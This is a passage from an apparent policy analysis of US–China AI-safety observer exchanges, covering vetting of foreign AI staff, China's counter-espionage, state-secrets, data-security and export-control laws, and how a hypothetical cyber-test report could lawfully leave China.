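AI companies already employ many foreigners on sensitive work, and one proposal for managing them might look like a way to admit observers. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, respond to the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which had cut off the company's own foreign employees from its best models. They argue that companies should scale background checks to what each employee can reach:

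- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government restricted-party lists.
- People who use unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests would also face a review of their travel, contacts and financial ties abroad.
- The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would go through something close to a government clearance investigation, with continuous monitoring.

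Companies would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Under the June memorandum, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting personnel, and Khawam and Schnabel want the government to provide that help.

Their main reason is that American AI depends on foreign researchers. They cite an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, and a finding that 72 percent of those educated in China now work at American institutions. Shutting out foreign researchers would send many of them to competitors.

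The strongest objection is that vetting cannot rule out pressure from Beijing. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the Energy Department's laboratories, a senator argued that Chinese law compels citizens to disclose information useful to the state, so an employee with a clean record could still become a source. This is a reason to limit what Chinese employees can access, but the argument goes too far if it treats every Chinese citizen as a spy, including those who left China to escape its government.

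California law is also an obstacle. A company that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee about the inquiry and let her request the report. A counterintelligence specialist quoted in the article objects that employees should not receive such assessments of themselves. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few roles. Either change would make it harder for an employee to contest a mistake, and the case of Wen Ho Lee shows that such mistakes happen.

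Even under this fairly liberal scheme, a Chinese engineer at an American company would probably be kept away from the tests most like level 4. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control military technology, set a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, and nobody can be sure beforehand that a model will not produce something those rules cover. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect companies to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw out weapons information but let them use the models for other work.

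Vetting is meant to catch people who are secretly loyal to another government, but a Chinese observer would openly work for one. A review of her foreign contacts would show that Beijing pays her salary and that she reports to it every month. An employee promises to keep the company's secrets and can be fired or imprisoned for breaking that promise. If the observer came as an accredited diplomat, the United States might be able to do little more than send her home.

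Parts of the scheme would still help CAISI at level 2. It could log the observer's prompts and the model's answers, decide in advance which kinds of test she may join, and keep her out of those that might produce weapons information. Background checks would mostly help CAISI verify whether she was the person Beijing had described.

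## Could an observer in China be treated as a spy?

An American whom CAISI sends to a laboratory in Beijing risks arrest, whereas a Chinese observer at CAISI mostly risks being denied access. The American's job is to gather information about a Chinese institute and report it to Washington, and China's definition of espionage covers much of that work unless the Chinese authorities have approved it. Approval can make nearly all of it lawful, but it cannot fully protect her if the authorities later change their minds.

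### What the 2023 revision changed

China adopted its Counter-Espionage Law in 2014 and revised it in April 2023, effective July 1 that year. The official English text is the NPC Standing Committee's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Article 4 lists five kinds of espionage and adds "other espionage activities", which leaves the list open.

One of the five kinds of espionage covers foreign organizations and individuals with no link to an intelligence service who steal, spy out, buy or illegally provide protected information. The 2014 law protected "state secrets or intelligence", according to Faegre Drinker's *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China* (2023). The revision added any other document, data, material or article "related to national security or interests". A training log from a Chinese laboratory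 might fit that description even if nobody had marked it secret. The law firm A&O Shearman reads the law as a warning that giving such unmarked items to parties abroad is illegal.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision of China's counter-espionage law changed. US authorities warned that the law left its new terms undefined. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who founded the website China Law Translate, called the revision "probably less consequential than some imagine", according to Vumetric's *US authorities warn on China's new counter-espionage law* (2023). He wrote that many of the amendments consolidated powers the authorities had acquired since 2014.

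The Criminal Law supports Daum's view. Article 111, which punishes people who obtain or supply information for foreigners, still mentions only state secrets and intelligence. But since 2001 the Supreme People's Court has interpreted "intelligence" as anything that concerns national security and interests and is not public, so a prosecutor could have brought a case over the training log long before 2023. The 2023 revision did more to widen what state security officers can punish without a trial than what prosecutors can charge.

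### Working for an espionage organization

The law is stricter with anyone connected to a foreign intelligence service. Accepting a task from an "espionage organization" or its agent is espionage, even if the person never obtains anything secret.

The State Council's 2017 implementing rules, written for the earlier version of the law, define an agent as someone who is instructed, commissioned or funded by an espionage organization or its members to endanger China's national security, or to get others to do so. The Ministry of State Security decides which organizations and people qualify. Japan's foreign ministry warns its citizens that it is unclear whom the authorities will put in these categories.

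This is awkward for CAISI because it coordinates with American intelligence agencies. The ministry would almost certainly regard the NSA as an espionage organization. If an NSA analyst gave the American observer a list of questions before her flight, she would arguably have accepted a task from one. Washington could reduce the risk by having CAISI alone write her instructions and giving Beijing a copy. Washington would find it much harder to promise that no intelligence agency would ever read her reports.

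### State secrets and work secrets

The State Secrets Law determines what her hosts may show her. The legislature revised it in February 2024, and the revision took effect on May 1. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) sets the old and new Chinese texts side by side. State secrets can concern defense, the economy, science and technology, and other subjects. They also include secrets that China has promised to keep for foreigners, so the law might protect material that CAISI lent to a Chinese institute.

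The national secrecy administration, sometimes with other central agencies, draws up the lists of what counts as secret. It publishes them only within "the relevant scope", so the American might never see the lists she was supposed to follow. If her hosts could not tell from the lists whether something was secret, the State Council's 2024 implementing regulations would require them to protect it provisionally and refer the question within ten working days. The secrecy authorities would then have ten working days to decide, so she might wait a month for an answer about a single log.

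Chinese law allows institutions to give secrets to foreigners. The 2010 version required approval from a central or provincial department and a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 law replaced those requirements with a reference to "relevant state provisions", but the implementing regulations still require a review, a signed confidentiality agreement and supervision of how the recipient handles the material.

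The rule covers two situations: giving secrets to a foreign organization, and letting foreign staff see secrets that they need for their work. The first situation fits an observer better. If she signed a confidentiality agreement only for herself, she couldn't report home, just as the Chinese observer couldn't under the American agreement. If the agreement named CAISI as the recipient, she could report to CAISI, which would have to keep the information confidential.

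The 2024 law also mentions work secrets for the first time. These are not state secrets, but matters that an official body produces or obtains in its work and that would cause some harm if leaked. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) describes their addition as perhaps the most important change and predicts that the general uncertainty will increase self-censorship. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the rules are aimed mainly at government staff. The regulations support this, since the penalty for a serious leak is disciplinary action against the officials responsible.

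The American would feel the effect indirectly, because a tester who could lose his job over an internal memo has good reason to refuse even a harmless question about it. She would also be at some risk herself, because a work secret could count as a document related to national security under the Counter-Espionage Law.

### What she could lawfully do at each level

| Access | What would make it lawful | What could still go wrong |
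|---|---|---|
| Level 1: meetings and published models | An invitation from the host is probably enough | She asks about unpublished matters, such as which ministry ordered a test |
| Level 2: use of an unreleased model | Permission from the host and from the company that owns the model | She keeps transcripts that contain the company's trade secrets |
| Level 3: weights, code or sensitive test materials | A secrecy review, then formal approval for anything secret | She copies a file that she had permission only to read |
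| Level 4: classified tests | Formal approval and a confidentiality agreement that names CAISI | She writes down or sends home anything beyond the approval |

At level 1, she has little to fear if she keeps to the agreed subject, because published information is not intelligence. At level 2, she may also encounter trade secrets. Since 2021, the Criminal Law has punished people who steal, spy out, buy or illegally supply trade secrets for foreigners, with up to five years in prison in ordinary cases. The company should therefore specify in writing what she may record, because the institute's permission alone might not cover the company's secrets.

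At levels 3 and 4, the approval should also specify whether the observer may take part in a test or only watch. Under the 2024 regulations, companies and institutions that do classified work must staff it with Chinese nationals unless the state makes an exception. The regulations also prohibit taking top-secret documents and files out of the country, though exceptions are possible.

### When a report home becomes an offense

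Suppose her monthly report gives the scores from a cyber test, describes the method, and mentions that two engineers recently joined the laboratory from a military university. If her hosts have approved the scores and the method for release, she can send both. But she learned about the engineers over lunch, and nobody approved that detail for release. An investigator could say she got it by spying out information related to national security. The Chinese text of the law uses the word 刺探, which means to pry into something. The word can apply even if she paid no one, broke into nothing and saw no secrecy stamp.

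An observer could also break the law by the way she sends or stores information. The State Secrets Law bans mailing documents that contain state secrets out of the country, requires official approval to carry them out, and bans sending secrets over the internet without the required protection. Under the 2017 rules, even a person entitled to know a secret holds it illegally if she takes the document away without completing the formalities, so leaving a notebook that contains secrets in her hotel room could be a violation.

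A third difficulty is that harmless facts can become a state secret when combined, and the 2024 law requires institutions to protect such data. One report on how many hours a test cluster ran reveals little, but six such reports might show when the laboratory is preparing a major model. In a criminal case, the secrecy authorities assess whether the material was a state secret or intelligence, but only after the observer has sent it.

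Her hosts could solve most of this by clearing every report in advance, but then Beijing could remove whatever it did not want Washington to know. It would be better to agree on a standard form before she arrives. The form might list test scores, hours of computing time and the models' digital fingerprints, and she could send those items every month without asking again. She would still need clearance for anything else, and China's separate rules on exporting data and technology would apply to the whole report.

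### What state security officers can do

The Ministry of State Security and its local branches enforce the Counter-Espionage Law. During a counterespionage assignment, officers can question people and, with approval from a senior local official, inspect phones and computers and obtain documents. In an espionage investigation, they can also search people and premises, examine a suspect's finances and freeze property. Anyone they question about espionage must answer truthfully.

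Officers can question a summoned person for up to eight hours, or up to 24 if the case is complex and might lead to detention or a criminal charge. They may not issue one summons straight after another. They must tell the person's family the reason for the summons, unless they cannot reach the family or telling them might hinder the investigation. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, found that the revised law added several of these powers, though other Chinese laws already contained most of them.

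Officers can also stop a suspect from leaving the country. Under the official text, the ministry can impose an exit ban on a Chinese citizen for fear of what he might do abroad, but on a foreigner only if he is suspected of espionage. Suspicion is still a low bar, because a provincial office can impose the ban before anyone files charges. The provision sets no time limit for suspects, but the authorities must lift the ban once the reason for it disappears. The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China's revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023) describes the bans more broadly, as available against foreigners whom officials consider a security risk after departure.

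Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, explains in *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* that state security officers act both as administrative enforcers and as criminal investigators. The penalties differ greatly between the two tracks:

- **Administrative penalties.** For espionage that does not amount to a crime, the NPC Standing Committee set a maximum of 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or more if the person profited. The ministry can also order a foreigner to leave. Deportation carries a ten-year ban on returning, and she cannot appeal the ministry's decision.
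- **Criminal penalties.** Joining an espionage organization or accepting its tasks carries ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in less serious cases. Obtaining or illegally supplying secrets or intelligence for foreigners usually carries five to ten years, but the range runs from less than five years to life. A court can impose the death penalty for either crime if the harm is especially grave.

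According to the critical essay *The New Amendments to the PRC's Counter-Espionage Law*, Chinese investigators can hold a criminal suspect incommunicado for six months before they decide whether to begin ordinary criminal proceedings. The 1980 consular convention between China and the United States requires Chinese authorities to notify American diplomats within four days of detaining an American, but it does not entitle the detainee to release.

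### How China has used these powers

The best-known cases involving foreign companies began before the revised law took effect. In March 2023, officers raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. Officers questioned staff at the consulting firm Bain in Shanghai in April and raided Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts, in May. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) linked the Mintz and Bain cases to wider worries about the revised law. The authorities later fined Mintz about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval, which is not an espionage offense, and released the five employees in March 2025.

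Also in March 2023, officers in Beijing detained an employee of Astellas, a Japanese drug company, as he was about to return home. In July 2025 a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage. According to Japanese press reports, the judges found that he had given information to Japanese intelligence for payment. If he did, the case resembles what any country would call spying. The trial was closed, so outsiders cannot check the evidence.

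Politics can also decide how a case ends. In May 2023 a Chinese court sentenced a 78-year-old American, John Leung, to life in prison for spying. He went home in November 2024 in a prisoner exchange.

In July 2025, the State Department confirmed that China had stopped an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving the country. His office, like CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. He had traveled to China privately, and the Washington Post reported that he had not disclosed his government job on his visa application. An observer would declare her employer, so she would not have that problem. But the case shows that China is willing to keep an American civil servant from leaving, even while the two governments are negotiating over trade.

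The arrests continued in 2026. *Beijing confirms arrest of US citizen Min Zin on espionage charges* (Shi, 2026) cites reports that officers detained Min Zin, who leads a research institute on Myanmar, in the southwestern city of Kunming on June 3. China's foreign ministry confirmed the arrest on June 12, the same day it announced a visit by Myanmar's president. The ministry said Min Zin was suspected of spying and endangering national security, according to *China arrests US scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of spying* (Reuters, 2026).

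At the end of June, China detained a Czech citizen, and in mid-July it confirmed that he was under investigation for endangering national security. AsiaOne's *Czech citizen detained in China faces espionage investigation* (2026) describes spying accusations by the Chinese and Czech governments that threatened a recent improvement in their relations. Neither case involved AI, but both suggest that a foreigner's safety can depend on her government's relations with Beijing, or on a third country she studies.

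The nearest precedent for an observer is the inspectors whom European authorities send to Chinese drug factories to check that medicines for the European market meet their standards. After the revised law took effect, some German inspectors refused to travel because they feared arrest as spies. They were government officials making lawful visits to factories that wanted them to come. But an inspector has to photograph equipment, copy records and ask why a batch failed, and the law did not guarantee that this was safe. Although China did not arrest these inspectors, their fear stopped the inspections they would have done. An observer program could fail the same way if qualified Americans declined to go.

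### Beijing's assurances

China's Ministry of State Security rejects this view. In a bilingual statement in April 2025, it said the law protects lawful activity and targets only a very small number of people. It added that the definition in Article 4 has clear criteria that reduce arbitrary enforcement and allow normal exchanges to continue. The ministry also pointed to procedural rules it published in April 2024 and to a hotline for complaints about its officers.

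According to the statement, foreigners are safe if they do not act for foreign spy agencies and have not stolen, bought, spied out or illegally provided state secrets or intelligence. It does not mention the documents, data and materials that the 2023 revision added. The omission may just be shorthand, but an observer is most likely to worry about those items, and a press statement does not bind a court.

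Some of the evidence supports the ministry. Many foreigners work in China without trouble, known espionage cases are few by comparison, and the Astellas verdict may have been sound. But the ministry's claim that the definition is clear is hard to accept. When Wu Yuliang presented the draft revision to legislators in 2022, he listed the unclear concept of espionage among the old law's problems, and the revision broadened the definition. Jens Eskelund, president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, said before the revised law took effect that members did not know how to comply and that even the meaning of "state secret" was unclear (Deutsche Welle, 2023).

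Ordinary exchange is also a poor comparison for an observer, because an observer at level 3 has to ask about sensitive subjects that a sales manager can avoid. The people around her would also have reasons to be suspicious. The law requires citizens to report espionage when they discover it, and CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その2）* (2023), a briefing by a Japanese export-control center, describes 2022 measures that reward such reports.

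### What official status would change

An American civil servant on an ordinary visa has no immunity in China, even if she carries an official passport. If the US embassy accredited her as a diplomat and China accepted her, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations would bar the Chinese authorities from arresting or prosecuting her, though they could expel her. China may not want someone with that protection working in a laboratory every day.

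China has a more flexible option in its 1986 regulations on diplomatic privileges, which allow the government to grant visiting foreigners the immunity necessary for their stay. An observer agreement could use that power without any new law, and could limit the immunity to official acts, as some arms control treaties do for inspectors. The two governments might disagree about whether a question an observer asked at lunch was an official act, so the agreement should specify who decides and require China to let her leave while the dispute is unresolved.

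An observer's diplomatic status must be in force when she needs its protection. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave who was working for a research organization, nine days after Canada arrested a Chinese executive at the United States' request. Canada suggested that he still had some diplomatic protection. China disagreed and held him for more than 1,000 days.

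Immunity for the American would not protect her Chinese colleagues. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, anyone who knowingly gives a spy information, premises or other help can be detained and fined, or criminally prosecuted in serious cases. If investigators decided that she had been spying, she could fly home, but the engineer who had explained the training code to her could face these penalties. Unless the agreement also protects the people who answer her questions, they will have good reason to tell her as little as possible.

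## What information and expertise may leave China?

Even after an American observer's hosts have checked her report for state secrets, she may be unable to send it to Washington. China also controls exports of data and technology, under separate laws administered by different agencies, and most of the duties fall on her hosts. They can be fined for letting a file leave China in breach of these laws, even if it holds no secret and nobody suspects her of spying.

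### How China grades data

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers any record of information, electronic or not. Officials grade data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. Core data, the stricter grade, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. State Council regulations in force since January 2025 define important data, the grade below, as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused.

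Ministries and regions draw up the catalogues of important data, and AI test results have no obvious place in them. A table of scores is probably neither important nor core data, but prompts that get a model to attack a copy of a real power-grid controller might be important data, because they show where the grid is weak.

Anyone in China who wants to send important data abroad needs a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The application goes to the provincial office, which has five working days to check that it is complete. The national office then has seven working days to accept it and 45 more to decide, which it can extend. Without an extension, these periods total 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks.

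The applicant must also show a contract or similar document in which the foreign recipient accepts duties to protect the data. A carmaker's head office in Stuttgart would sign one without much trouble, but CAISI would find it harder because it works with American intelligence agencies and must answer freedom-of-information requests.

Under Article 24 of China's Data Security Law, the state can open a national security review of any data activity that affects or might affect national security. The decision is final, so a host who loses cannot appeal.

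This system covers data that goes abroad. The regulator's guidance treats data as exported when someone sends it out of China, or when people abroad can look it up or download it from a server inside China. An observer who reads a log on her host's computer in Shanghai is not abroad, so she can probably read it before any assessment. If her laptop copies her notes to a CAISI server in Maryland every night, each copy is an export.

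Testing can also export data. Testers often use a second model to grade the first one's answers, and if the grader is an American model reached over the internet, every answer leaves the country. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology news site, cites a September 2026 Gizmodo report that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

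### Would CAISI count as a law enforcement body?

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The ban covers data of any grade or amount, so it could apply to a table of scores. Fines range from 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious.

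On an ordinary reading, CAISI is not a law enforcement body. It cannot fine anyone or demand documents, and companies give it their models voluntarily. But the law does not define "law enforcement body", and Chinese officials use 执法 (enforcement) to describe the work of many administrative agencies as well as the police. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2022 rules apply the same ban to foreign "law enforcement bodies" for industry, telecommunications and radio, which in most countries are regulators.

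The question is harder because CAISI's parent, the Department of Commerce, also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has its own criminal investigators. If CAISI passed the Bureau an observer's note that a Chinese laboratory was training on smuggled chips, the laboratory would have supplied evidence to an enforcement agency, even though the observer worked for CAISI.

Beijing has recently taken a hard line on foreign administrative investigators. On August 19, 2026, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion center, the Justice Ministry found that the European Union had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities while investigating the retailer JD.com under its foreign subsidy rules. That finding rests on a different regulation, so it does not settle what Article 36 means. An issue of the bulletin published two weeks earlier reported that China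 had stopped its product-certification bodies from hiring American firms for follow-up factory inspections. According to a commentary in that issue, the step was partly meant to keep Americans from collecting technical data, such as solar inverter firmware, during site visits.

A careful host would therefore ask for approval, but would first have to work out whom to ask. The industry ministry decides on data in its sector. For other data, the law refers only to "the competent authorities", which could mean the Justice Ministry, the ministry that supervises the host, or both.

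An agreement between the two governments could remove most of the doubt. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties and agreements that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, and an exchange of observers is reciprocal. The agreement could approve a fixed set of reports in advance. Beijing would probably ask in return that CAISI withhold the reports from export enforcement officials. The commerce secretary, who oversees both CAISI and export enforcement, could order that, but he could not bind the Justice Department or the intelligence agencies.

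### Names, conversation logs and the 2024 easing

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 governs personal information. Article 41 repeats the ban on giving data to foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies. For other transfers abroad, the sender must ordinarily tell people who will receive their information and, if it relies on consent, get their separate consent. Depending on the amount, the sender also needs a security assessment, a certificate from an approved body, or a standard contract filed with the regulator. State bodies must store personal information in China and carry out a security assessment before sending any abroad, which matters if the host is a government institute.

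The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and important government networks, to keep the personal information and important data they collect in China inside the country unless they pass an assessment. An amendment that took effect on January 1, 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan and widened the state's power to act against people abroad who endanger China's cybersecurity. It also gave the law its first article on AI, which commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The article supports an institute's testing but does not address sharing the results with foreigners.

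In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration relaxed the rules on transfers, after years of complaints from business. Three of its changes would help an observer:

- If no authority has told the holder, or announced publicly, that some data is important, the holder need not treat it as important when exporting it.
- Data from activities such as trade and academic cooperation can leave without any of the three procedures if it contains no personal information or important data.
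- A sender that does not run critical infrastructure can export ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without them. Sensitive information, such as health records, does not qualify.

The first change probably matters most. A host who is unsure about a file of test prompts no longer has to assume that the file is restricted if the authorities have said nothing about it. But the easing applies only to the regulator's own procedures, not to Article 36, the rules on state secrets or the controls on technology.

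### When a demonstration becomes an export

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military and nuclear items, items with both civilian and military uses, and other goods, technology and services that bear on national security, along with their technical data. Article 2 describes two kinds of export: moving a controlled item out of China, and a Chinese citizen or organization providing one to a foreign organization or individual. The second resembles the American deemed-export rule but differs from it in several ways that matter to an observer.

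| Question | American rule | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make the export? | Anyone who releases the technology | Chinese citizens and organizations |
| Where? | Inside the United States | No place specified |
| What counts? | Technology and source code, but not compiled programs | Any controlled item, including goods and services |
| Who is foreign? | Most people without citizenship, permanent residence or refugee status | Foreign organizations and individuals, with no stated exception for residents |
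| When has it happened? | When the foreigner actually learns the technology | When someone "provides" the item, a word the law does not define |

A host in Shanghai has less certainty than one in Maryland about what the law restricts. The State Council's 2024 regulations on dual-use items extend export controls to gifts, exhibitions, cooperation and transfers "by other means", so the host could reasonably worry that they cover demonstrations.

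The Chinese law is also wider because it does not specify where a transfer must take place. A Chinese citizen working as an observer in Maryland who explains controlled technology to her American colleagues may therefore be exporting it from China under Chinese law. The American rule does not apply to American citizens in this way, although other American rules cover technology they take or send abroad.

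Both countries require licenses mostly for items on a list. China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration publish the Chinese list each year, most recently in 商务部's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). The ministry can also require a license for an unlisted item by notifying the exporter, much as the US Commerce Department did with its letter to Anthropic. The ministry issues the licenses and has 45 working days to decide on an application. It can also treat destinations differently. In August 2026, the Shenzhen bulletin reports, it ordered strict case-by-case review of drone technology going to the United States and withdrew the simplified licenses.

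Article 32 bars people in China from giving foreigners information about export control if doing so could endanger national security. An observer who asks how her hosts decided that a file was not subject to export control might be asking them to violate the article.

### The technology catalogue and the October 2026 draft

AI models have come up mainly under another system, the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, which the commerce ministry keeps with the science ministry under the Foreign Trade Law. Prohibited technology may not be exported, and restricted technology needs a license. The commerce authorities first have 30 working days to issue a letter of intent, and until they do, the exporter may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party. After the contract is signed, the exporter applies for the license itself, which takes up to 15 more working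 days. This process suits commercial sales better than observation, because an observer has no contract and does not know months in advance what she will ask.

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern medicine and solar power.

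荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) reports that one proposed prohibition covers large models trained on China's core data, and another covers high-performance agents used mainly in critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the same two prohibitions and quotes analysts who expect the new catalogue not to impede international exchange.

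The draft uses technical thresholds for restricted models. According to 荣, a model's core technology needs a license if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if its abilities rank in the world's top ten. The 10^26 threshold matches the one in the American control on model weights, which Washington deleted a month later. The third threshold moves, since a model can drop out of the top ten when another developer releases a better one.

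AI agents have their own thresholds. A planning method would be restricted if it can break a job into 20 or more steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of them. A system in which 60 agents work at once would also be restricted if it meets tests of speed and agreement.

Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt from the controls. This exemption is important in China because companies there publish many of their best models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so 荣 expects the controls to cover it and not the open versions of the other two. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, are also public. An observer could therefore study several of China's most capable models at level 3 without a technology license.

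A commerce ministry spokesperson explained that the draft's test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad. Using a closed model through a programming interface, an app or a website is not an export. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is, though the ministry promises automatic licenses where the company keeps control, for example on its own overseas cloud. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the same distinction. Critics of the American letter to Anthropic proposed a similar one.

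Under the draft, CAISI could query a closed Chinese model from Maryland as long as the model ran on the company's servers in China. If CAISI asked for a copy to run on its own machines, the company would need a license, which probably wouldn't be automatic because CAISI would hold the weights.

The ministry also offers automatic licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources, for open-source releases and for work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, will get further help with exports for capacity building, technology sharing and rule-making. An observer program could qualify as joint research or standards work if the two governments designed it that way.

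Two entries in the draft would hinder safety testing more than any threshold on models. One would prohibit exporting technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other would restrict exporting AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws. Cyber tests check whether a model can do these things. A test score would not reveal the technology, but a full description of how testers got the model to write a working virus might. The hosts would have to leave that description out, because prohibited technology cannot be licensed for export.

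The comment period closed on November 15, and the ministries had not published a final catalogue by early December. Meanwhile, exporters of any technology in the draft must register with the commerce ministry beforehand, stating the technology's recipient, destination, use and price. Registration applies to sales of ownership, licenses for use abroad, changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, and any other case the ministry specifies. Lending CAISI a closed model would probably count as a license for use abroad. Hosting an observer in Shanghai fits none of the named cases, but the ministry could add it with a notice.

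### Who may travel, and what a Chinese observer may say

Since early 2026, China has also limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a September 28 Bloomberg report that InternetUA summarizes. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission too, even for a short trip. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the government has not published a list of the people restricted.

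Officials became more worried after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company that built an AI agent in China and then moved its headquarters to Singapore. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

The State Council then published exit and entry regulations, in force since September 15, 2026. They let the commerce ministry and other departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or technology trade and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Officials presenting the regulations cited the illegal transfer of technology abroad as one reason for them. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) calls the restrictions sweeping, and ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes alarm among ordinary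 citizens and foreign businesses.

The rule requires a breach, so on paper it is narrower than that alarm suggests. The Shenzhen bulletin notes, however, that a possible danger is enough and that this ban has no maximum length, while other bans in the same article last from six months to three years. The authorities must ordinarily give the person written reasons and information on how to challenge the decision, but they can withhold these where national security might suffer.

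Beijing can approve travel for an observer it wants to send, but the limits affect whom it will choose. A ministry official who knows little about training methods is a safer choice than a leading engineer from DeepSeek, though she will understand less of what CAISI shows her.

Once in Maryland, the Chinese observer could lawfully discuss published papers and open models, describe China's public regulations, and give her opinion of a CAISI test. She could describe how her institute scores answers if the institute had cleared that for release. She would need permission to explain an unpublished training method, and she could not lawfully disclose state secrets or work secrets anywhere.

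Article 36 of the Data Security Law binds people "within" China, so it probably would not stop a Chinese observer from speaking from memory in Maryland. It would still bind a colleague in Beijing whom she asked to email a file to CAISI. Once her ministry has filed one of her reports, the report is government data on a Chinese server, and the ministry might need approval to send CAISI a copy. CAISI should therefore get its copy from her before she sends the original home.

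She also has to think about her return. Under the exit regulations, a citizen who commits an offense abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving China again for up to three years. The Shenzhen bulletin advises companies to license the technology before sending engineers abroad, and to protect themselves by keeping travel approvals, training records and lists of what they handed over. Her ministry could do the same for her. A written list of permitted subjects would let her answer an American colleague's question without guessing how an investigator might later describe the conversation.

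### From a server in Shanghai to a desk in Washington

Suppose a Shanghai company lends an unreleased closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters to a laboratory in the Chinese network. The American observer watches the model try 300 times to break into a simulated company network and succeed 41 times. She wants to send Washington the score, a ten-page account of the method, the full transcripts, and 500 real user conversations that the testers used to write their prompts. Assume the October draft has become final unchanged.

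Before anything leaves China, the company must agree in writing to what the observer may record, and the laboratory must review the package for state secrets and work secrets. Each part of the package then goes through a separate procedure.

| What she wants to send | Question for the hosts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The score: 41 of 300 | Does Article 36 apply to CAISI? | Probably the industry ministry |
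| The account of the method | Does it contain restricted or prohibited technology? | The commerce authorities, with advice from the science authorities |
| The transcripts | Are they important data, and do they contain controlled technology? | The Cyberspace Administration for the data, the commerce authorities for the technology |
| The user conversations | Can the laboratory make them anonymous, or get consent? | The laboratory, and the Cyberspace Administration if an assessment is necessary |

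The score is the easiest information to send abroad. It contains no technology or personal information, and it needs no security assessment unless an authority has designated it as important data. If the industry ministry has already approved reports of this kind under an observer agreement, the observer can send it the same day. Without an agreement, the laboratory has to ask whether CAISI is a law enforcement body, and the law sets no deadline for an answer.

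Whether the account of the method may leave China depends on how detailed it is. A description of the simulated network and the scoring rules should be allowed. If two pages explain how the testers led the model to find an unknown flaw in a firewall, those pages may contain restricted technology. The laboratory could apply for a license, but cutting the pages would be quicker, because the two stages of the application would take up to 45 working days plus the time to write and sign a contract.

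The transcripts are the most useful to Washington and the hardest to send. Some of the 41 successful runs contain working attack code, and a transcript that shows how to produce more of it could fall under the prohibition. If the industry ministry has also designated this kind of attack data as important, the laboratory needs a security assessment for the remaining runs, which takes 57 working days or longer. The hosts could let her read all 300 transcripts in Shanghai, record a digital fingerprint of each file, and keep the files on their own server. CAISI could later check that nobody had altered them, but only if Beijing gave someone access to the files again.

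The user conversations should probably stay in China. Ordinary chats contain names, addresses and health complaints, and the 2024 exemption does not cover sensitive information. Removing these details from 500 conversations would take a few days, and truly anonymous text no longer counts as personal information, but Washington could learn almost as much from invented conversations.

If the laboratory applies on the day the test ends and every office takes the full time allowed, the score could arrive within a day and the permitted transcripts after nearly three months. By then the company may have released the model, in which case CAISI could run the 300 attempts itself.

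## How did earlier inspection agreements get past such laws?

Governments mostly left the laws that obstructed inspections in place and wrote exceptions for people sent under a particular agreement. Laws on exports, secrecy or entry were an obstacle each time, both when foreign inspectors worked inside American chemical plants and at the gates of a Utah rocket factory, and when American inspectors read files that the Chinese government had once refused to release.

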